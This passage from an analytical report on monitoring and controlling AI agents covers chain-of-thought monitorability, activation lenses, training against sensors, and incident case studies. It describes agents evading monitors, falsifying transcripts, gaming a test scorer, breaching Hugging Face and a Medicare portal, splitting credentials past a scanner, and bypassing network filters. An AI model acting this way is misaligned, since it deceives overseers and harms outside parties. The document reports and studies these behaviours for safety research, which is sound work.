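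Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning, necessity and propensity. A model has to reason in writing when a problem is hard enough, but on easier problems it may do so only out of habit, and it could lose the habit. The habit has helped with monitoring, since models have often written something like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Necessity is a firmer basis for monitoring, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part might be simple enough for the model to leave out. Some harmful acts also take little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust models with more important work.

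OpenAI measures a model's monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, read what the first wrote and answer a question about what it did. In some tests, researchers insert a hint into the task and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took to solve a mathematical problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is essentially the share of cases the monitor catches when the behaviour occurred, multiplied by the share it clears when the behaviour did not occur. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets 0.

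Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitorability had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. This bad result is easier to believe because OpenAI published it itself, when it had most reason not to.

According to the system card, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that read everything. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and answers did better on Astra. Part of that improvement is real, because Astra's answers more often disclosed the use of a hint. In one test, however, Astra scored better only because it was worse than Sol at concealing confidential figures.

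*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits monitorability into legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning a reader would need). Most of Astra's decline looks like a loss of coverage. Its chains of thought were shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly so. Where Astra did write at length, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. On one set of health questions, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them, so a monitor reading it would have no cause for suspicion.

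Astra also depends less on written reasoning than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluations suggest that the length of task a model can complete without it may have grown about tenfold. As that length grows, Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer, so the text showed nothing about how it had reached that answer.

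Astra could answer the question in the mug example without working anything out. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text, so the argument from necessity still seems to hold for hard tasks. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, most often against monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor built for the test, which could also see Astra's actions, missed almost nothing. Most of these results show only what Astra can do on request. But in some cases Astra tried to avoid a monitor on its own initiative, merely because it knew one was there, which Sol had not done.

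The architecture may change as well. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, in which activations go through some of the same layers more than once before the model writes the next token. In the 100-layer example, going through every layer twice would allow 200 steps between tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies were likely to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Both men's names are on the 2025 paper. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but outsiders cannot check this.

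OpenAI has also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It has not published the limit. Choosing a number would not require new science, and the same is true of its capability thresholds.

### Reading the activations

A model computes even when it writes nothing, so researchers also try to read its activations directly. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one pattern, such as the activations of a model writing insecure code. Anthropic considers activations useful to monitor because they correspond to the model's own reasoning and the model can't easily control them. But a probe learns from examples, and researchers rarely have real examples of a model planning something dangerous. They make artificial ones instead, and a probe that works on those may fail on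 real cases.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does not need examples of the behaviour in question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. The lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, for the current token and for later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 sample texts. In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is

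J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer, h_final for those at the last one, and E for the average. Multiplying the activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's own last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words.

The lens averages an activation's effects across texts. Suppose that raising one activation by 1 raises the score of the word "fake" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, and lowers it by 1 in a third. The average effect is 1, so the lens treats an activation of 2 as adding 2 to the score for "fake". An effect that appears in only one unusual text mostly disappears from the average, leaving a general tendency to say the word.

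Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it counted to five and found the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these contents to the thoughts a person can put into words, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts posture unnoticed.

The results from safety tests are more relevant here. During some evaluations, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional" when the model had written nothing similar. Removing the corresponding representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and its behaviour changed. It also suggests that some good results in behavioural tests depend on the model believing that the situation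 isn't real. A developer could repeat important tests with these representations removed and treat any large difference as a warning.

Researchers can check a tool like this by giving a model a known fault and seeing whether the tool reveals it. Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens this way on two models. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and the lens produced the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

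These results are impressive, but the words are much easier to interpret for somebody who knows the fault. A blind audit, in which the investigators know only that something may be wrong, is a harder and more realistic test. Success also depends on the investigators' access. A customer who can only send the model questions can't use the lens, while a developer can combine it with the training data and further experiments. Even a successful blind audit wouldn't solve the calibration problem, because somebody put the fault there on purpose.

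Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A more serious limit is that most of what a model represents lies outside the part that the lens reads. A model with that part suppressed can still write fluently and draw many inferences automatically, although it struggles with complex reasoning. The lens would therefore probably pick up traces of an elaborate plot, but it might miss a bad habit that needs no deliberation.

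### Why training on a sensor spoils it

If developers train a model until a sensor detects less misbehaviour, the readings alone can't show whether the model misbehaves less or hides it better. The earlier example of a model that learns to fool a test showed this problem, which can arise with any sensor. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its chain of thought mentions the cheating in 90 of those 100. The developer penalises the mentions, and after more training the monitor finds only nine cases in 1,000 runs. The model may now cheat in ten runs and mention it in 90 per cent of them, or it may still cheat in 100 and mention it in 9 per cent.

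The rewards may favour the second outcome. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Say that honest work on a hard task earns 0.6 on average, that cheating earns 1, and that the developer deducts 0.5 when the chain of thought admits to cheating:

| What the model does | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
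|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and does not admit it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, open cheating becomes worse for the model than honest work, but hidden cheating becomes its best choice. Without the penalty, the model still benefits from cheating but gains nothing by hiding it, so the developer can read its admissions, find the flaw in the task and fix it.

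This is why OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the graders during reinforcement learning and rewards only the results. Korbak and colleagues point out that hiding it removes only the direct pressure. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Over many training runs, even repairing flawed tasks can select for cheats that monitors don't notice. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case, because training a model to reason in safer ways might improve its alignment enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other.

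Developers have not always managed to hide the chain of thought from graders. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research, a safety research group outside the company, examined the discovery in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

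Anthropic's record is worse. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then. These mistakes resemble the ferry's open doors, because a developer can check which text its graders receive without understanding neural networks.

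OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading took place in Astra's training. If that is right, Astra's decline had another cause, which OpenAI is still looking for. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew especially during reinforcement learning, in step with its ability to do without one. So keeping the sensor out of training, though necessary, was not enough in this case.

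The same damage can happen to the other sensors. Training meant to reduce deception, such as the anti-scheming training that Apollo Research and OpenAI have tried, could damage behavioural tests. One precaution is to keep some tests in reserve. OpenAI wrote its test of whether Astra would get around an automated reviewer after it finished training the model, so Astra can't have learned the answers to that test.

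Activations are harder for a model to control, but training changes them as well. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared, so in this case the readings and the behaviour had changed together. But if a developer rewarded the model for producing those readings, the word "honest" might appear even though the model didn't behave honestly, so the lens is most useful as a check if developers don't use its readings as a training target.

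### What developers can ascertain today

All three sensors are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If ten of 100 models have a hidden objective, and an audit finds six of the ten and raises no false alarms, then four of the 94 models that pass still have a hidden objective. Passing the audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, which is useful but hardly reassuring if the model will have access to a power grid. In reality, nobody knows how many models have hidden objectives or what share of them an audit would find.

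How much a developer can ascertain depends on the variable:

| What the developer wants to know | Whether it can find out today |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can do a specified task | Yes if it succeeds, but a failure may be sandbagging |
| How often it misbehaves in familiar work | Roughly, from large samples and realistic simulations |
| Whether it suspects a test | Often when it does, but silence proves little |
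| Whether it intends harm in a task that requires long reasoning | Often, while the chain of thought stays readable |
| Whether it intends harm in a task that requires little reasoning | Not reliably, except through its actions |
| Whether it has a hidden objective | Sometimes if it has one, but no method can show that it has none |
| Whether it would deceive people in a new, high-stakes setting | No |

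The first two variables concern what a model does, and to observe them a developer mostly needs enough well-designed tests. The last two concern what it would do in situations nobody has tried, and more recording won't settle them without a better process model. Anthropic's researchers ask how a developer could feel comfortable widely releasing a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory, a question developers can't yet answer with any of the sensors.

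The variables in between depend a good deal on how developers behave. The chain of thought is the best evidence developers have about a model's intentions in long tasks, and they could lose it through a grading error, a new architecture or a training method whose side effects they don't understand. Careful checks would prevent the grading error, and a company can choose not to adopt a new architecture. To guard against side effects, it can measure monitorability during training and go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls, even before anybody knows why.

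## The observability condition and the conduct of agents

A developer that can't predict what a model would do in a new situation can still watch what it does. Thousands of copies may be running inside the company at once, writing code, taking tests or practising tasks in training. A computer can record their actions, such as running a command or contacting an outside server, without any theory of neural networks. The sensors are session logs, programs that read the logs, people who check what the programs flag, and outsiders who report something odd.

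### Coverage and detection delay

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor or a person examines. Detection delay is the time between an event and when somebody who could act on it learns of it. This delay is the first part of the loop delay, which also includes the time to decide and act.

A company that records everything its agents do still fails the observability condition if nobody reads the logs. Similarly, a camera on the car deck of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* would have been no use if nobody was watching the picture. Logs are still worth keeping because investigators can consult them after an incident, but by then they can only learn from the event and limit the damage.

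A high coverage figure can mislead, because misconduct isn't spread evenly across sessions. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor reads 9,000 of them, all ordinary coding. The other 1,000 are security tests with the safeguards turned off. If one coding session in 1,000 and one test in 100 go badly wrong, there are nine bad coding sessions and ten bad tests a day. The monitor covers 90 per cent of the sessions but fewer than half of the bad ones. If it recognises 80 per cent of the misconduct it reads, it catches about seven cases out of 19.

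### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a gap like this in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had long monitored chains of thought, but mainly when its staff used coding agents, and less in research such as training and tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But they could all reach the same internal store of software packages, and they used it to post messages to one another.

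Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

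The agents sent about nine messages a minute for more than five days. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours to read them all, so only an automated monitor could have kept up.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's timeline, writes that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but not which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already told the police about the intrusion when it disclosed the attack on 16 July.

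OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and responders connected the activity to the cybersecurity test. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

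OpenAI received its first alert eight days after its agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, and connected the alert to that intrusion on the ninth day. The alert came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the intrusion.

There had been earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
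- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test, and they found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was not necessary.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

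OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs, and OpenAI did some of each. On 27 June the sensor worked, and people learned much about what the agents were doing. They then made a poor decision, and what they had learned did not reach the people who might have made a better one.

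The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and researched extensively how to do it, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In each case, the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's team had not seen that report before publishing, and the two accounts may concern different records. Either way, it makes sense to have the machine record what it does separately from the agent's transcript, and OpenAI is adding sensors that do this.

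### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

In June, OpenAI set an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

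Nobody noticed the break-in when it happened. OpenAI found it later while reviewing what it described as billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours later. On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.

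The shutdown came 88 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in, at least 29 more before it emailed the agency, and five while the agency responded. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the break-in to 18 June, so it counts 84 days to the email rather than 83.) A better monitor could have shortened only the time before OpenAI knew. OpenAI could have sent the email in August with what it already knew, and Sam Altman acknowledged to Australia's prime minister that the company's procedures had not been good enough.

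In another case, outsiders found the evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

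OpenAI reacted much faster in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work. It had published an account by 25 September, so it must have noticed within five days.

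| Event | Who noticed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 2 days or less for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI to identify its agents |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | Up to 54 days |
| Posts on the German wiki | Outside researchers made it public | Not known |
| Claude in misconfigured tests, from April | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
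| Training run, 20 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days |

The average of these delays shouldn't be taken as typical. If a company stops 95 incidents out of 100 within an hour and the other five harm somebody outside, the public will probably hear only about the five, so public cases look worse than the average. But the table also can't include incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest delays of all. Nobody outside the companies can tell which bias is larger. The cases do show that long delays happen, including at companies with large security teams.

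### What the developers changed

OpenAI had started to improve its monitoring before it knew about Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up. In one case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together later. A monitor that judges each action separately may approve every step of such a plan.

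OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, assesses where it is heading, and can pause a session and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. A severity rating should account for what an action could have done, because the harm it actually does depends partly on luck.

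OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the model. It published this on the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The two statements don't conflict, because the monitor covered staff use of the model, while the attack came from test runs.

After the attack, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI's technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning, similar to the 30-minute review delay in the composite company that Carlucci and colleagues described. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the total delay can reach an hour. At the average rate of the July message board, the agents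 would exchange about 550 messages in that time. The target doesn't cover the time between an agent's action and the monitor surfacing it, which could be the longest part of the delay.

Anthropic found a similar gap. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that its work to monitor agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents that began in April. That seems fair, since a small sample would usually have missed such rare runs.

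Anthropic then built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it recognises either, it responds with almost no delay, blocking the action before it happens, ending the task and alerting a person. The riskier training environments use a modified version, which Anthropic designed to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage".

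Anthropic's post gives no coverage figure more precise than "most", and OpenAI's report gives only its goal of covering everything. A percentage would be more useful, but only if the company also said what it was a percentage of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A figure for customers' chats alone could have been close to 100 per cent for those eleven months, even though the contractors' chats weren't covered.

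Developers can examine some tasks more closely than others. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its cybersecurity test, and the test's creators had already warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Watching agents more closely on unsolved tasks would have covered much of the risk with little effort. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken even less, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

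Close reading is also expensive. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mainly to examine about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. If all of it had gone on the transcripts, that would be about $300 each. Routine monitoring has to be far cheaper, so it will be less thorough.

More alerts don't help if people dismiss them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice on 27 June. A company can check for this by planting known cases of misconduct and counting how many reach somebody who acts on them. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test its detection, but it would have to extend them to test the people who answer the alerts too.

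### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders mostly see only what agents do to systems outside the company. Hugging Face had its own logs, and the researchers who studied the wiki rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. If an agent damages only its developer's internal code, outsiders have no comparable records and depend on the developer's willingness to report the damage.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six incident reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare case was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", for security reasons. Keeping a flaw private until the owner has fixed it is reasonable, but this doesn't explain why the owner had to wait for an email.

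The law currently adds little, at least in the United States. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed there so far would not cover events like these. If he is right, the 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 would not have applied.

The METR investigation is the best example so far of outsiders examining a developer, and it also shows how much they depend on the company. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. It excluded its own response and planned remedies, and it could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators spent six days on the premises and took no payment apart from the free computing credits. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it. OpenAI also invited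 them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out what was missing.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The question of why OpenAI didn't stop the test on 27 June was outside their scope, and a reader who trusts their counts of agents and messages may still want somebody else to investigate it.

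METR has since called for independent investigations that go further. According to The Decoder, these would cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company on a continuing basis, wouldn't have to wait for an incident and an invitation. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. How much these evaluators can observe will depend on their terms. An evaluator who sees only the company's monitoring alerts will miss whatever the monitors miss. One who can randomly sample every kind of agent activity, including tests and training, could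 estimate how much that is. An evaluator also needs some way to report a serious problem without the company's consent, or the public will learn only what the company agrees to release. A company that can cancel the arrangement at any time also keeps some influence over the evaluator, as METR's experience suggests.

### Whether the gaps needed new science

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but had not used them on the right work. It says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail when it made this claim, and misconduct is easier to recognise when you know what it looks like. The alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June. Still, the claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and reaching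 the internet from a supposedly sealed test is a clear signal even without a chain of thought.

Money and computing power were part of the problem. In August, Altman said in an interview quoted by Zvi that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research. A company can do that as soon as it decides that monitoring matters more than other uses of that compute, and it can also decide to email a government agency on the day it learns of a break-in.

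Some of the difficulty is scientific, however. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected that agents working on separate tasks would build a message board, and a monitor can easily miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of. Anthropic says that its pre-release audits did not reveal that its models had problems this severe, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. It calls the field "unsettled science". The decline in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought is further evidence of this difficulty. A developer can still log network traffic and commands when it can no longer follow a model's reasoning, but those records reveal a plan only once the agent has begun to carry it out.

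## The action condition and changing how a model behaves

A developer can set every weight in a model to any number, but it can't directly choose how the model will behave. Nobody can calculate which values would make a large model honest. The developer is like the owner of a safe who has forgotten the combination and can turn the dials to any numbers but doesn't know which ones open the door. Three dials with 100 numbers each allow a million combinations, and a model with billions of weights allows far more. The same problem arose with observation, where a developer can read every weight and still not know whether the model would deceive a customer.

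Leveson's action condition requires only that a controller be able to affect the state of the process, so changing a few weights at random would meet it. To steer, a controller must be able to bring about a state it chooses. The rank test for the cart was a test of steering because it checked whether some sequence of pushes could take the cart to any chosen state. R can steer in Ashby's three-by-three game because it can get *b* or *c* on every turn as reliably as *a*.

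Training makes the search for good weights practical because the model's score shows whether each small change to the weights helped. The developer chooses how to score the model and gets whatever behaviour happens to raise that score.

### The law of requisite variety

Even a controller that knows exactly what each response will do can have too few responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby calls this limit the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose there are six disturbances and R has two responses:

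| Disturbance | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | d | a |
| 3 | b | e |
| 4 | e | b |
| 5 | c | f |
| 6 | f | c |

No letter appears twice in a column, so if R always gives the same response, the six disturbances lead to six different outcomes. R does better by answering odd-numbered disturbances with α and even-numbered ones with β, which leaves only *a*, *b* and *c*. No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes, because each letter appears at most once in each of the two columns and so can cover at most two of the six rows. If only *a* is acceptable, R succeeds against two of the six disturbances.

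In general, with r disturbances, c responses and no outcome repeated within a column, at least r/c outcomes remain. Ashby also writes this with logarithms:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O, V_D and V_R are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. In the example, using base 2, this gives 2.58 − 1 = 1.58, which is the logarithm of 3. Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of outcomes.

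By the same law, the amount of information a regulator can receive and send limits what it can control. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million. Even perfect intelligence wouldn't be enough, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

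The bound depends on no outcome repeating within a column. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound drops to r/(kc), so with k = 3 two responses might be enough to hold six disturbances to a single outcome. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering. They reject a popular version of the law in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complex environment.

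### What the law means for a widely used model

To apply the law, we have to decide what counts as the regulator. If it is the trained model, the disturbances are the messages it receives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. But the model can write just as many replies, and one reply often works for many messages. For example, a refusal has much the same effect however somebody words a request for a bomb recipe. Comparing the number of messages and replies therefore rules out very little here, and the hard part is recognising which messages call for a refusal.

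The law is more restrictive when the regulator is the developer. After releasing a model, the developer can't answer each message itself. It can retrain the model, change its instructions or adjust a filter, but each of these changes usually affects every user. Suppose two people send the same request to find flaws in a web server, one to repair it and the other to break in. A single rule makes the model either help both or refuse both, so the result is wrong for one of them. When OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, it added a second response, which helps as long as the company can tell the two kinds of user apart.

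Chin and colleagues' requirements for control include requisite variety, which they say depends partly on how often a controller can intervene. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. If a jailbreak spreads in a day, a developer that can release only one fix a month is poorly equipped to respond, even if it has a hundred possible fixes.

### Instructions, training and direct edits

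*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways to steer a model: changing its input, its parameters (weights) or its activations.

The easiest input to change is the system instructions, which are text that the developer places before the user's message. The model processes both together, and the instructions shift the probabilities of its next words. A developer can write or withdraw instructions in minutes. But they work only to the extent that training has made the model follow them, and a user's message or a web page given to the model can shift the probabilities the other way.

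Further training changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and training makes those answers more likely. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies pairs of answers, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning uses scored attempts instead of examples. All three can alter many weights, though the developer can limit the change with LoRA. A block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves these unchanged and adds the product of two thin blocks, for example 4,000 by 32 and 32 by 4,000, which together contain only 256,000 numbers.

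Researchers can also edit activations while the model is running. They first look for a direction v that corresponds to some concept, for instance by subtracting the average activations for requests the model answers from those for requests it refuses. Adding a multiple of v to the activations h strengthens the concept. If v has length 1, they can remove the concept by computing

h − (h·v)v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the subtraction removes the first component and leaves the second unchanged, giving (0, 4). The edit lasts only while it is turned on, but researchers can make it permanent by building the same subtraction into the weights.

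It is hard to know how large an edit to make at each layer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the effect of small edits as roughly linear and uses control theory to calculate the edits. In theory the method could induce or suppress any concept, and the paper shows that it could also induce harmful behaviour. Such an actuator works equally well for anyone who has the weights, including someone who stole them.

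### Formal tests of controllability

Since 2023, several groups have tried to define controllability for language models. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) starts from the observation that a well-trained model gives every meaningful sentence some probability, so any of them could eventually appear. It calls a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model almost certain to produce it within a limited number of steps.

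In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how well a short prompt can control a language model's next token. They treated a Wikipedia passage as the starting state and a prompt placed before it as the control input. They counted a token as reachable if some prompt within a set length made it the model's top choice. On three models with 7 to 40 billion weights, prompts of up to ten tokens could reach the token that actually came next in the passage at least 97 per cent of the time, and the 75 tokens the model had originally ranked highest at least 85 per cent of the time. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

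Anyone who writes the prompt has this control, including users. The leading method for finding such prompts had already produced jailbreaks. A developer wants some behaviours to be reachable for itself and others to be unreachable for everybody, so a large reachable set is partly a problem. The experiment also tested control of only one token at a time, which is far less than an agent's conduct over several hours.

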